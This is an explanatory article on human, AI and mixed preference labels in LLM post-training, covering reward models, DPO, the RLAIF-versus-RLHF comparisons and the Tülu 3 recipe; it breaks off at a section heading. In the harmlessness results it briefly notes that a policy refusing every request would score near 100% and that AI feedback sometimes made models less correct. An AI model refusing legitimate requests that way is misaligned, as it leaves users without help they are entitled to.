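# Human, AI and mixed preference data in post-training: what the comparisons show

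## How preference data are made, and where people enter

Each record in a preference dataset contains a prompt, two answers, and a mark on the answer that a person or a model judged better. Developers use these records in post-training, which turns a language model pretrained on large amounts of text into an assistant people can use. Either a paid annotator or another language model can mark the better answer. The model does it for a small fraction of the price, and since 2022 researchers have disagreed about how much of the work people still have to do.

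Developers collect comparisons because many more people can pick the better of two answers to a hard question than can write an ideal answer on demand. Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers that somebody has to produce. Preference training, which normally follows SFT, uses choices between answers instead.

### A pair and its label

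*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, includes an example from PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries judged the answers of 21 language models. A participant asked who the president of South Africa was. Flan-T5-XXL replied "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The participant preferred GPT-4's answer, so it is the "chosen" answer of the pair and the other is the "rejected" one.

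In this example the chosen answer was also the better informed, but it need not be. Nathan Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his online textbook, that "chosen" means only better than the alternative. Both answers may be wrong, or both right, and a model can still learn from the pair. The label is also less detailed than the annotator's judgement. Anthropic's early annotators marked their preference on an eight-point scale, from strongly for one answer to strongly for the other, but the researchers kept only which answer was preferred for training.

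### From pairs to a trained model

There are two common routes from a pile of pairs to a better model. The older one begins with a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a single score. Developers usually build it by taking a pretrained language model, removing its final layer and fitting a new one that produces a number. They train it with the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952 and links scores to choices:

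$$P(\text{chosen answer wins}) = \sigma(\Delta) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}}, \qquad \Delta = r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the chosen answer, $y_l$ the rejected one, $r$ the score and $\Delta$ the gap between the two scores. The further the chosen answer's score rises above the rejected one's, the closer the predicted probability of that choice comes to 1. Training minimises the negative logarithm of this probability, averaged over all pairs.

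Suppose a half-trained reward model gives the Ramaphosa answer 1.2 and the Zuma answer 0.4. The gap is 0.8, so the model assigns a probability of $\sigma(0.8)$, or about 0.69, to the choice the participant made. Its loss on the pair is $-\ln 0.69$, or about 0.37. Training widens the gap, which lowers the loss. Only the gap enters the formula, so a single score has no meaning by itself, and adding 10 to both scores would change nothing.

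Now suppose the labeller had chosen the Zuma answer by mistake. With the same scores, the loss is 1.17, and training pushes the scores in the wrong direction. The strength of the push is one minus the probability the model gave to the label, so the wrong label pushes harder (0.69) than the right one would (0.31).

Once the reward model is ready, reinforcement learning puts it to work. The policy, which is the language model in training, writes answers to prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The goal is to find the policy $\pi$ that maximises

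$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model as it stood after SFT, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy has moved away from that copy, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. Without the penalty the policy can drift towards peculiar answers that the reward model happens to overrate.

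The newer route skips the reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the fact that the objective above has a known best solution: the reference model's probability for each answer, multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Turn that equation round and the reward becomes $\beta$ times the logarithm of the policy's probability over the reference model's, plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. In a comparison of two answers to the same prompt, that extra term cancels. Put the result into the Bradley-Terry formula and out comes a loss on the policy itself, known as DPO:

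$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

In a hypothetical DPO run on the same pair, with $\beta$ at 0.1, the reference model gives the long Ramaphosa answer a log-probability of −60 and the two-word Zuma answer −8. At the start the policy is identical to the reference model, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is $\ln 2$, about 0.69. Some steps later the policy gives the two answers −55 and −11. The chosen answer has gained 5 and the rejected one has lost 3, a difference of 8, and multiplying by 0.1 gives 0.8. The reward model had the same gap in the earlier example, so the probability is again 69% and the loss again 0.37. The long answer is still far less likely than the short one, but the DPO loss depends only on changes relative to the reference model.

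Neither loss has a term for who labelled the data. Liu, Shi and Sun describe reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) as differing from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) only in that it replaces the probability that a person prefers an answer with the probability that an AI labeller does. The effect of this change depends on how the two probabilities differ, and the kind of difference matters as much as the size.

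*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the textbook by Lambert (2026), gives a rule of thumb that human preference data are high in noise and low in bias, and synthetic preference data are the reverse. If 90% of people would choose answer A over answer B, but noise makes annotators press the wrong button one time in five, A's share drops to 74%. The gap in reward shrinks by about half, but A still wins, and more labels sharpen the estimate. If a labeller is instead biased and always picks the longer answer, and B is longer, B wins every time, and more labels from that source don't fix this. The rule is only approximate, and the textbook also warns that human annotators share some biases, including a liking for answers that flatter the user.

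### Six places for human judgement

Besides marking the winner in each comparison, people can shape the result by writing the prompts, writing or influencing the answers, drafting the labelling guidelines, supplying the data used to train the AI labeller, and judging the finished model.

Lambert names prompt writing as one of the main remaining uses of human data, because the prompts determine which topics the model trains on. An AI labeller also needs instructions, just as an annotator does, and these usually come from people. In Constitutional AI, the 2022 Anthropic method that gave RLAIF its name, people wrote a list of principles and a model used them to choose between answers. Rafailov and colleagues describe such methods as a weak form of human supervision through a text rubric. Early post-training also relied heavily on answers that people had carefully written, so when a model that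 has been through it labels pairs, its labels partly reflect human judgement.

Two experiments differ in how much of the preference data AI produced. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) compares summarisation and dialogue models trained at Google on human labels with ones trained on AI labels. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) compares existing human datasets with pairs that models produced from start to finish.

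| Stage | AI arm, Lee and colleagues | Synthetic arm, Banerjee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Reddit posts and conversations with an assistant, from people | Written by a model playing a randomly drawn persona |
| Answers | Same pairs as the human arm | Both from a model with 8 billion parameters |
| Labels | PaLM 2 Large | Qwen-3-32B, by majority of 32 votes |
| Guidelines | Researchers' prompt, selected for agreement with human labels | Researchers' prompt |
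| Labeller's own training | Already instruction-tuned | Already post-trained |
| Final evaluation | Human raters | AI judge, using answers that people had preferred as the reference |

In the Google experiment, switching from human to AI labels removed people only from the labelling step, and even there not entirely. To find a good labelling prompt for summaries, Lee and colleagues tested eleven variants on pairs that people had already labelled with confidence, and used the variant that agreed with those labels most often. Agreement rose from 76.1% with the plainest prompt to 78.0% with the best. None of those human labels went into the AI arm's training data, but they determined which prompt produced the AI labels that did.

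Banerjee and colleagues also produced prompts and answers without people, but still needed people at the end. Their AI judge compared each new answer with one that people had earlier preferred, and two of the paper's authors marked 50 comparisons per task by hand to check the judge's reliability.

Human arms are mixed too. Models usually write the answers being compared, and may also help annotators judge them. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) let annotators consult search engines and leading AI assistants, but not leave the decision to the assistant, and counted the results as human annotation. By contrast, the Stanford Human Preferences dataset used no annotators. Its labels come from Reddit scores, with a comment counted as preferred if it outscored an earlier comment on the same post, though comments also earn votes for being funny or visible.

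### Arms and mixtures

Each arm is therefore named only for who labelled its training pairs. People labelled every pair in a pure human arm, and an AI labelled every pair in a pure AI arm. A mixed arm has both kinds of label, and researchers have built mixed arms in three different ways.

Pooling puts all the labels in one training set and weights them equally. If 1,000 human labels are pooled with 99,000 AI labels, the human labels carry 1% of the weight in the average loss, so they do little to correct any consistent leaning in the AI labeller.

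Targeting directs human labelling to the pairs where the AI label is probably wrong. Suppose an AI labeller has marked 10,000 pairs and got 2,000 wrong. People who recheck 500 pairs at random will correct about 100 mistakes, but they will correct about 250 if the 500 come from a region where half the labels are wrong. Such a region is hard to find without already knowing the right answers. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) looks for it with a reward model trained on the AI labels themselves. It flags pairs as likely errors when the reward model's ranking contradicts the AI label or when the model scores the two responses almost equally.

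Debiasing uses human labels to estimate the AI labeller's systematic error. People and the AI label the same modest set of pairs, and the estimate is the difference between the training loss computed with the AI's labels and the loss computed with the human ones. In *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026) subtract that estimate from the loss on a much larger set that only the AI has labelled. They recommend this over pooling human and AI labels, which in their view does not generally remove the bias and may reinforce it.

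### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Researchers measure what a component contributes by running an ablation, in which they change or remove that component and keep the rest of the system the same. For labels, this means training two models that differ only in who labeled the pairs. When a public model trained only on AI labels scores well, it shows that AI labels were good enough for those scores. This is not an ablation, because nobody trained a matching model on human labels, so it doesn't show whether human labels would have done better.

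In a comparison of human and AI labels, the prompts and answers have to match, or a difference in subject matter or writing quality will be mistaken for a difference in labels. The starting model, training algorithm and settings have to match for the same reason. Lee and colleagues come close to meeting these conditions. Their reward models all started from PaLM 2 Extra-Small and trained on the same pairs, with the original human labels in one arm and AI labels in the other. One small difference is that the AI labels were graded (0.6 against 0.4, say), while each human label only marked one answer as better.

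The same evaluator should also score both models, preferably one unrelated to the AI labeller. Xia and colleagues cite evidence that AI judges favour long answers, answers shown first, and answers from models similar to themselves. If the labeller and the judge both favour long answers, the model trained on AI labels will score higher for having learned to write them.

The remaining choice is how many pairs each arm gets. Human labels cost far more than AI labels, so an experimenter can match the arms on number of pairs or on spending, but not both. That choice can decide which arm does better. Suppose a company wants a model to summarise customer complaints, and a human label costs $1 and an AI label 2 cents. The company has people and an AI labeller each mark the same 2,000 pairs, and trains one model on each set of labels. Readers prefer the human-label model's summaries to the old system's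 58% of the time, and the AI-label model's 54% of the time, so human labels do better. But the $2,000 spent on human labels would buy 100,000 AI labels, and a model trained on that many reaches 63%. With equal spending, AI labels do better, even though the quality of both kinds of label is unchanged.

Which result a firm should go by depends on whether it is short of text or money. If it has only enough complaints on file for 2,000 pairs, it can't use another 98,000 labels, so it should go by the equal-count result. The other result applies when text is unlimited but the budget is fixed.

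Banerjee and colleagues compare preference datasets on an equal budget. The datasets differ in prompts and answers as well as labels, and the models also differ in SFT, because each dataset's chosen answers were used as its SFT examples. The study is therefore useful for deciding which dataset to buy, but it is poor evidence of how much the labels alone matter. Banerjee and colleagues seem to recognise this when they conclude that how a preference was produced, and how closely the answers resemble the desired output, matter at least as much as whether a human took part.

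### The three views

One view is that AI labels are enough. Lee and colleagues argue that models trained on them can perform about as well as models trained on human labels, at much lower cost. A second view is that human labels carry something AI labels lack. Lambert writes that cheaper alternatives have clearly not replaced human data completely, and points to the mix of human and AI feedback behind NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets and Nemotron models. A third view is that a few human labels guiding many AI labels work better than either source alone. Liu, Zeng and colleagues put this into practice by showing their AI labellers pairs that people had already checked.

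## The case that AI labels can replace human labels: RLAIF against RLHF

People who think AI labels are enough argue that large language models judge which of two texts is better much as people do, so replacing human labels with AI labels should produce much the same model. Until 2023, nobody had directly tested whether the resulting models were similar. Anthropic had used AI labels in Constitutional AI in 2022, but it trained the reward model on human and AI preferences together and did not compare the two.

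Lee and colleagues ran the first direct comparison of RLAIF and RLHF that year and published it at ICML in 2024. The models they used are long out of date, but people who think AI labels can replace human labels still cite the experiment.

### How the experiment worked

PaLM 2 Large labelled the pairs, and the much smaller PaLM 2 Extra-Small was trained as the policy. The three tasks were summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful answers in a conversation, and giving harmless ones. The summary task used 92,000 comparisons that OpenAI had collected, and each dialogue task used a little over 40,000 from Anthropic.

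To label a pair of summaries, the researchers gave PaLM 2 Large a definition of a good summary, the post and both candidates, and had it write out its reasoning. They then asked it which summary was preferred, and used the probabilities it assigned to the tokens "1" and "2" rather than its written reply. They repeated the procedure with the candidates in the opposite order and averaged the two results.

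Each pair of responses is labelled twice, with the order reversed the second time, because models tend to favour a position. PaLM 2 Large picked the same position both times in 18% of pairs, and it was nearly always the first. PaLM 2 Extra-Small did so in 56% of pairs, nearly always picking the second.

Suppose the labeller gives summary A a probability of 0.9 when A comes first and 0.3 when it comes second. The average is 0.6, and this "soft" label goes straight into the reward model's loss:

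$$-\,p\,\log\sigma(\Delta)\;-\;(1-p)\,\log\big(1-\sigma(\Delta)\big)$$

Here $p$ is the label (0.6) and $\Delta$ is A's score minus B's. The loss is lowest when $\sigma(\Delta)=0.6$, a gap of about 0.4, and training reduces any larger gap. A human label has $p=1$, so the loss keeps falling as the gap grows. Doubtful pairs therefore have little influence in the AI arm, but in the human arm a choice the annotator was barely sure of counts as much as a confident one.

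Two further details slightly weaken the comparison. For summaries, the reward model trained on AI labels started from the SFT model, while the one trained on human labels started from plain PaLM 2 Extra-Small, because each arm scored higher with that start. To choose which saved version of each policy to send to the human raters, the researchers used an off-the-shelf language model to judge four candidates against the SFT model, and also read a dozen examples themselves. AI judgments therefore had some influence on the human-label policy too, which may have made the two policies more alike than their labels alone would have.

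### What the raters preferred

Three people ranked the answers in each evaluation instance, with no ties allowed. The length-corrected figures estimate the result if both answers had been equally long.

| Comparison | Summaries | Summaries, length-corrected | Helpful dialogue | Helpful dialogue, length-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF over SFT | 71% | 59% | 63% | 61% |
| RLHF over SFT | 73% | 61% | 64% | 61% |
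| RLAIF over RLHF | 50% | 47% | 52% | 50% |

None of the differences between RLAIF and RLHF in the uncorrected columns is statistically significant.

Lee and colleagues corrected for length because both trained policies had learned to write longer summaries, which raters tend to prefer. The summaries averaged 164 characters for RLAIF and 161 for RLHF, against 132 for SFT. The researchers fitted a logistic regression that predicts the raters' choice from the ratio of the two summaries' lengths, then used its prediction for summaries of equal length. They call the method imperfect because it assumes the regression captured the effect of length correctly. If it did, more than half of each policy's lead over SFT on summaries came from length. RLAIF and RLHF still roughly tie after the correction.

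When the researchers compared the summaries side by side, they found that the RLHF summaries sometimes included plausible but made-up details, such as an age that was not in the post, where the RLAIF summaries did not. The RLAIF summaries had more run-on sentences. Raters who scored 70 examples blind for accuracy, coverage and coherence found no significant difference, though a sample that small could detect only a large one.

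RLAIF beat RLHF on the harmlessness task. Raters judged each answer separately, because many pairs were equally safe, and marked 88% of RLAIF's answers harmless, against 76% for RLHF and 64% for SFT. Correcting for length widened RLAIF's lead over RLHF slightly, to 91% against 78%. The lead is statistically significant and is the study's strongest result for AI labels.

The harmless rate is also a narrow measure, since a policy that refused every request would score close to 100%. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025), a tutorial, cites later work by Li and colleagues in which basic RLAIF made models more harmless but sometimes less correct, which the harmless rate alone would not show. Li and colleagues responded by combining AI feedback with human feedback.

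### Labellers no larger than the policy

One objection is that the AI labels came from a much better model than the one being trained. Lee and colleagues describe training a reward model on AI labels as a form of distillation, which transfers some of a large model's knowledge to a small one. A laboratory training its largest model has no larger model to supply the labels, so it could not benefit in this way.

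To test this, *RLAIF vs. RLHF* used an instruction-tuned PaLM 2 Extra-Small to label the summary pairs for a policy of the same size. It was a poor labeller by the usual measure, agreement with human labels. It agreed 62.7% of the time, compared with 73.8% for PaLM 2 Small, 78.0% for Large and 50% for guessing. Raters still preferred the resulting policy to SFT 68% of the time. The policy trained on Large's labels scored three points higher, but the difference was not significant ($p=0.07$).

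The researchers also tried removing the reward model. A reward model is trained on answers written before the policy's training starts, so it becomes less reliable as the policy changes. In direct RLAIF, a language model scores each new answer during training. They ask it for a rating from 1 to 10, weight each possible rating by its probability and rescale the average to run from −1 to 1. If the model gives 6 a probability of 0.2, 7 a probability of 0.5 and 8 a probability of 0.3, the average is 7.1, which a linear rescaling turns into a reward of about 0.36.

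Direct RLAIF with Extra-Small as the scorer beat SFT 74% of the time on summaries (65% after length correction) and 66% of the time on helpful dialogue. It also beat the same-size policy trained through a reward model, 60% to 40%. In the dialogue run, the scorer and the starting policy were the same model, so the policy improved without an outside judge.

These figures look as good as RLHF's 73% and 64%, but they compare each policy with SFT, and Lee and colleagues report no head-to-head comparison between direct RLAIF and RLHF. The results show that a model can improve by training on its own ratings. They don't show whether it improves as much as it would on human labels, which is what a laboratory with no larger labeller needs to know.

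### Less accurate reward models, equal policies

In an appendix, Lee and colleagues report how accurately each reward model predicted human preferences held out from training. The models trained on human labels were more accurate than those trained on AI labels on all three tasks: 79.3% against 74.2% on summaries, 76.0% against 67.8% on helpful dialogue, and 72.1% against 69.7% on harmless dialogue. Yet the policies trained with the AI-label reward models tied with the human-label policies on two tasks and beat them on the third.

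Part of the gap may arise because the held-out labels come from the same collection as the human arm's training labels. That arm's reward model could gain accuracy by learning those annotators' habits, which help little when other people rank the final answers. If this explained the whole gap, the AI labels would be no worse than the human ones, and a developer would be wrong to reject them for low accuracy on an old dataset.

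But in another result from the same paper, the less accurate reward model produced the policy that raters preferred. Lee and colleagues trained two reward models on AI labels for summaries, one with labels from a plain prompt and one with labels from a detailed prompt that asked for reasoning. The plain-prompt model was more accurate, at 77.9% against 74.2%, but raters preferred the policy trained with the detailed-prompt model 59% of the time, a significant margin. Neither reward model had trained on human labels, so neither had an advantage from doing so. Lee and colleagues point out that this is only one pair of policies.

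A second explanation is that accuracy leaves out something training needs. It counts how many pairs a reward model puts in the right order and ignores how far apart it puts them. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, studied that distance through reward variance, the spread of scores across the answers a policy is likely to write:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi}[r(x,y')]\big)^2\Big]$$

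The time a policy needs to improve by a fixed amount provably grows at least in proportion to $\mathrm{Var}^{-1/3}$, where $\mathrm{Var}$ is the variance of the scores of the policy's answers to a prompt, averaged over the training prompts. If all the likely answers get nearly the same score, the policy gets almost no training signal, even if the scores rank the answers correctly.

Suppose a policy usually writes one of four answers, equally often, and two reward models score them on the same scale from −1 to 1. From worst answer to best, the first model gives 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53. It orders all six pairs correctly, and the variance of its scores is 0.000125. The second gives 0.1, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.9. It gets one of the six pairs wrong, but the variance of its scores is 0.085, which is 680 times as large. Razin and colleagues' lower bound on training time rises as this variance falls, and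 it is about nine times as long for the first model. In experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters, they found that training on an imperfect reward model could work better than training on the true reward.

Reward variance may explain the tie between RLAIF and RLHF, but Lee and colleagues don't report it. It's also unclear whether variance would favour AI or human labels. Soft AI labels lower it by keeping the scores of doubtful pairs close together, but random errors in human labels also shrink the gaps between scores. If variance does explain the tie, a developer can't use reward-model accuracy to choose between labellers. The choice would also depend on the policy, because Razin and colleagues show that the same reward model can give clearly different scores to one policy's answers and nearly identical scores to another's.

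The accuracy test may also have used unrepresentative summaries. OpenAI's models wrote the held-out summaries, but during training the reward model had to score summaries from a PaLM 2 policy, so an advantage on the test might not carry over to training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), a study of which reward errors harm training, supports this with newer models. Accuracy on RewardBench 2, a public test set for reward models, was much worse at predicting which reward model would produce the best policy than accuracy on the prompts used in training. It correlated negatively with the policies' improvement.

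The explanation least favorable to RLAIF is that the human labels produced a slightly better policy and the evaluation was too small to detect it. In a synthetic setting where they could measure both, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, found a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the policy trained on it. With a weak correlation, a five-point advantage in accuracy might raise the win rate by only a point or two. *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024) reports that moderately accurate reward models produced better policies than the most accurate ones, but other reward models judged those policies, whereas Lee and colleagues used people.

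These explanations could all be partly true, and the paper's results can't show how much each contributes. Lee and colleagues conclude that the only way to judge a reward model is to train a policy with it and have people evaluate the result. Later studies that measure only reward-model accuracy therefore can't confirm or refute their finding that RLAIF and RLHF perform about equally well.

### "No significant difference" and "equivalent"

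A non-significant result means only that the data are consistent with no difference between two policies. Showing that they are equivalent requires ruling out every difference large enough to matter, which takes many more comparisons.

Lee and colleagues collected about 2,000 rating instances across all their evaluations. If 500 of them went to the head-to-head comparison of summaries, the 95% margin of error is about 4.4 points. The 50% result would then be compatible with a true rate from about 46% to 54%, and the length-corrected 47% with one from about 43% to 51%. For helpful dialogue, the test split held only about 670 prompts, so the margin would be nearly 4 points even if raters saw every one. Narrowing it to 2 points would take about 2,400 independent prompts. Having three raters per prompt narrows the margin less than rating three times as many prompts would, because the raters usually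 agree.

The evaluation results also varied between sessions. In the main comparison, raters preferred RLAIF summaries to SFT summaries 71% of the time. In the experiment on labelling prompts, a policy trained with the same prompt and labeller beat SFT 67% of the time. That four-percentage-point difference is twice the gap between RLAIF and RLHF.

*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) sets out what researchers would need to do to claim that AI and clinician labels are equivalent. They would train two models that differ only in whether clinicians or an AI supplied the labels. Before looking at any results, they would fix a non-inferiority margin, the largest loss in performance they would accept.

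Lee and colleagues set no such margin. Suppose they had required RLAIF's win rate against RLHF to be at least 45%, even at the lower end of the margin of error. With the sample sizes above, RLAIF would pass comfortably on helpful dialogue. On summaries, it would just pass with the raw figures and fail with the length-corrected ones. So the data make a large advantage for human labels unlikely on these tasks, but don't rule out a small one.

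The choice of tasks also limits the claim. Lee and colleagues tried a fourth dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, but dropped it because neither the RLAIF nor the RLHF policy improved meaningfully on the SFT model after correction for length. Two policies that learn nothing will also tie, so a tie counts as evidence only where training on the labels demonstrably improved the policy. Policies did improve on short summaries and everyday conversation, but a general-purpose model can already predict fairly well what people like in those tasks. Lambert notes that the early claims of complete replacement rest largely on chat tasks. He advises newcomers to start with AI feedback and expects larger operations to add human feedback eventually.

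Lee and colleagues make no claim for harder domains, and write that carefully trained human experts should remain the gold standard in medicine, law and employment. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) supports their caution, though it tested AI judges rather than AI labellers. Medical specialists and three frontier models compared the same answers from clinical AI tools. The models generally agreed with the specialists about which tool was best, but not about the order of the rest. Agreement, measured by Kendall's tau (1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones), averaged 0.47 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.27 for Claude Opus 4.8 and −0.20 for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5's score was low partly because it favoured its own answers. If models like these labelled training pairs in this field, their labels would probably differ systematically from the specialists'.

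### Later comparisons

The 2023 finding that RLAIF can match RLHF on summaries and dialogue has been cited more often than it has been replicated. The GRAPE tutorial and Liu, Shi and Sun both report it, citing Lee and colleagues. A full replication would have people and a current model label the same pairs, train a policy on each set of labels, and have people judge the results. Each of the newer studies covers part of this. In medicine, Abou Mrad and colleagues found several models that had been trained on AI judges' scores, but no prospective study that separated the effect of AI labels from that of clinicians' labels.

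Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) ran the most similar labelling test in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*. They had Gemini 3 Flash relabel 155,577 comparisons from Arena, a public site where users vote between two models' answers. Its labels matched the users' votes 68% of the time, ten points below PaLM 2 Large's agreement with human labels on summaries, although Gemini 3 Flash is a far more capable model.

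The two figures come from very different data. Lee and colleagues measured agreement on summaries only for pairs where the annotator had been confident, and such pairs are probably easier to match. Arena's votes come from anonymous users with many kinds of requests, and two users might well disagree. Even a better labeller can't consistently agree with partly random votes, so low agreement is weak evidence about whose labels are better.

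Driss and colleagues then trained small reward models on each kind of label. A model trained on 45,000 human votes predicted held-out human preferences better than one trained on 110,000 Gemini labels, when every example in each set had equal weight. Lee and colleagues' appendix reported the same kind of accuracy gap with an older labeller. But the test preferences, like the human training votes, came from Arena users, so this comparison also favours the model trained on human votes. And because Driss and colleagues did not train policies, nobody knows whether the gap would have disappeared at that stage, as it did in 2023.

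Banerjee and colleagues trained policies on helpfulness and summaries with newer open models. They criticise Lee and colleagues for leaving out what each label costs. Their own results don't settle whether the 2023 tie between AI and human labels holds, because the arms of their experiment differ in more than the labels.

The result of one comparison depended on how the researchers trained the policy. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) used a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations, to label pairs from Anthropic's dialogue data. Four annotators compared the resulting policies with ones trained on the 50,000 original human labels, making 250 comparisons for each pair of policies.

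With DPO, human labels produced a better policy than the probe's labels, which still clearly beat random ones. With IPO, a variant of DPO that stops widening the gap between two answers once it reaches a target, the probe's labels produced the better policy. The study attributes the difference to DPO's greater sensitivity to wrong labels. The margin of error is around 6 points with 250 comparisons, but an AI judge favored the same policy in every contest. Lee and colleagues used reinforcement learning throughout, so the tie they found may not hold for a developer who trains on the same labels with DPO.

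## Open recipes without human preference labels: Tulu 3 and its successors

DPO is common in published post-training recipes, and several of the best-documented ones use no human preference labels. A number of these build on *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. *Tülu 3* turned Meta's Llama 3.1 base models into assistants and released the weights, data and code. Its first author, Nathan Lambert, also wrote the textbook on RLHF.

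Tülu 3 went through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as maths problems. Across the developers' twelve benchmarks, the 70-billion-parameter version averaged 76.2, against 74.1 for Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, which Meta built on the same base model. At 8 billion parameters the scores were 65.1 and 62.9. Meta had combined human and synthetic data, so a recipe without human preference labels can evidently beat one with them. But the two recipes differ at every stage, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the preference labels.

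### How the Tülu 3 team made its pairs

Tulu 3 adapts its method for building preference data from UltraFeedback, a 2023 dataset in which GPT-4 rated answers from a pool of models. For each prompt, four models drawn at random from a pool of 22 each wrote an answer. For some prompts, the team instead compared an answer from Tulu's own SFT model with answers from other models. The paper calls these pairs on-policy, although only one of the two answers comes from the model in training.

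GPT-4o then rated every answer from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness. The answer with the highest average became the chosen one, and the team picked the rejected one at random from those that scored lower. Suppose four answers average 4.75, 4.25, 3.75 and 3.25. The first is chosen, and the other three are equally likely to be the rejected one, so the gap between the two may be 0.5, 1 or 1.5 points.

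The final mixes differ slightly between the two smaller models:

| Source of prompts | Pairs, 8B | Pairs, 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Reused from SFT, one answer from Tülu | 19,444 | 19,444 |
| Reused from SFT, answers from other models | 96,911 | 96,911 |
| Older Tülu prompts with constraints added | 65,530 | 65,530 |
| UltraFeedback | 41,635 | 41,635 |
| WildChat, containing constraints | 10,792 | 10,792 |
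| WildChat, reused from SFT | 17,207 | 17,207 |
| WildChat, new | none | 82,783 |
| Persona instructions | 19,890 | none |
| Total | 271,409 | 334,302 |

People wrote many of these prompts. The three rows from WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations with chatbots, supply a tenth of the 8B pairs and a third of the 70B pairs. The reused prompts include some that volunteers wrote for OpenAssistant and some that expert workers wrote for No Robots. GPT-4o wrote the persona instructions, starting from 33 examples that the researchers wrote by hand.

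The persona pairs needed no ratings. GPT-4o rewrote an instruction to remove one constraint, such as a limit on the number of paragraphs, and answered the rewritten version. That answer could serve as the rejected one because it broke the constraint in the original instruction.

The team trained on the pairs with a variant of DPO that divides each answer's log-ratio by its length, to counter labellers' preference for long answers. Reinforcement learning against a reward model reached a slightly lower average and took 28 hours on two machines, while DPO took 4 hours on one.

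### What the ablations varied

Lambert and colleagues chose GPT-4o after testing five AI labellers on the same 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts and answers. Policies trained on GPT-4o's labels averaged 57.3, compared with 57.2 for Llama 3.1 405B, 57.0 for GPT-4 Turbo, 56.9 for GPT-4o mini and 56.6 for Llama 3.1 70B. Five SFT runs that differed only in their random seed varied by 0.3 points, so most of the gaps between neighbouring labellers mean little. Lambert and colleagues also favoured GPT-4o for its price and convenience.

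This is a proper ablation of labels, but it has no arm in which people label the same answers. Adding that sixth arm would have allowed a direct comparison of human and AI labels. The existing five show that a developer can switch between strong AI labellers with little loss in benchmark scores, though five labellers that share a bias would also produce similar policies.

In other ablations, adding pairs with new prompts steadily improved the results. Four answers to a prompt can form six pairs, but when the team expanded UltraFeedback from 64,000 pairs to 383,000 in this way, without new prompts, the average score barely changed. Prompts that the model hadn't seen in SFT worked slightly better than reused ones, and including Tülu's own answers worked better than using only other models' answers.

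The team's best mix also beat HelpSteer2, a much smaller dataset rated by human annotators, at 8B. The same mix beat UltraFeedback, whose labels all come from AI, by 1.8 points at 8B and 3.3 at 70B. Its larger and newer set of prompts and answers could explain both results, so the win over HelpSteer2 isn't clear evidence that AI labels are better than human ones.

The team left HelpSteer2 out of the final mix because of its prompts, not its labels. Some of the prompts came from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that users had posted online without agreeing to their use in training, and the team considered ShareGPT's legal status doubtful.

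### The regeneration test

One experiment comes closer to comparing human and AI labels. Lambert and colleagues took the prompts from three open preference datasets, HelpSteer2, UltraFeedback and MultiPref, and ran them through their own pipeline, in which models from the pool wrote new answers and GPT-4o rated them. DPO gave better results on the regenerated datasets than on the originals.

For HelpSteer2, this replaced human labels with AI labels on the same prompts. It also replaced the answers, so two things changed at once:

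| | Human labels | AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| Original HelpSteer2 answers | Trained | Missing |
| New answers from the pool | Missing | Trained |

Suppose a policy trained on the original dataset scores 58 and one trained on the regenerated dataset scores 60. The new answers may have raised the score by three points, while using AI labels instead of human ones lowered it by one. Or the new answers and the AI labels may have added one point each. Only one of the missing runs, with either human labels on the new answers or AI labels on the original ones, could distinguish these explanations. The second run needed no annotators, because GPT-4o could have rated HelpSteer2's original answers.

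The UltraFeedback result suggests that the new answers explain the improvement. The dataset's original labels already came from GPT-4, so regenerating it improved it without removing any human labels. GPT-4o may be a better labeller than GPT-4, but the test of five labellers suggests that such a change adds a fraction of a point. The original answers were more out of date than the labeller. Lambert and colleagues suspect that most of them came from models less capable than the 70B model they were training.

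The test therefore suggests that someone with an old preference dataset, human or synthetic, may do well to keep its prompts and remake the responses and labels. It doesn't show that GPT-4o's labels were better than the annotators'.

### Ranking whole datasets

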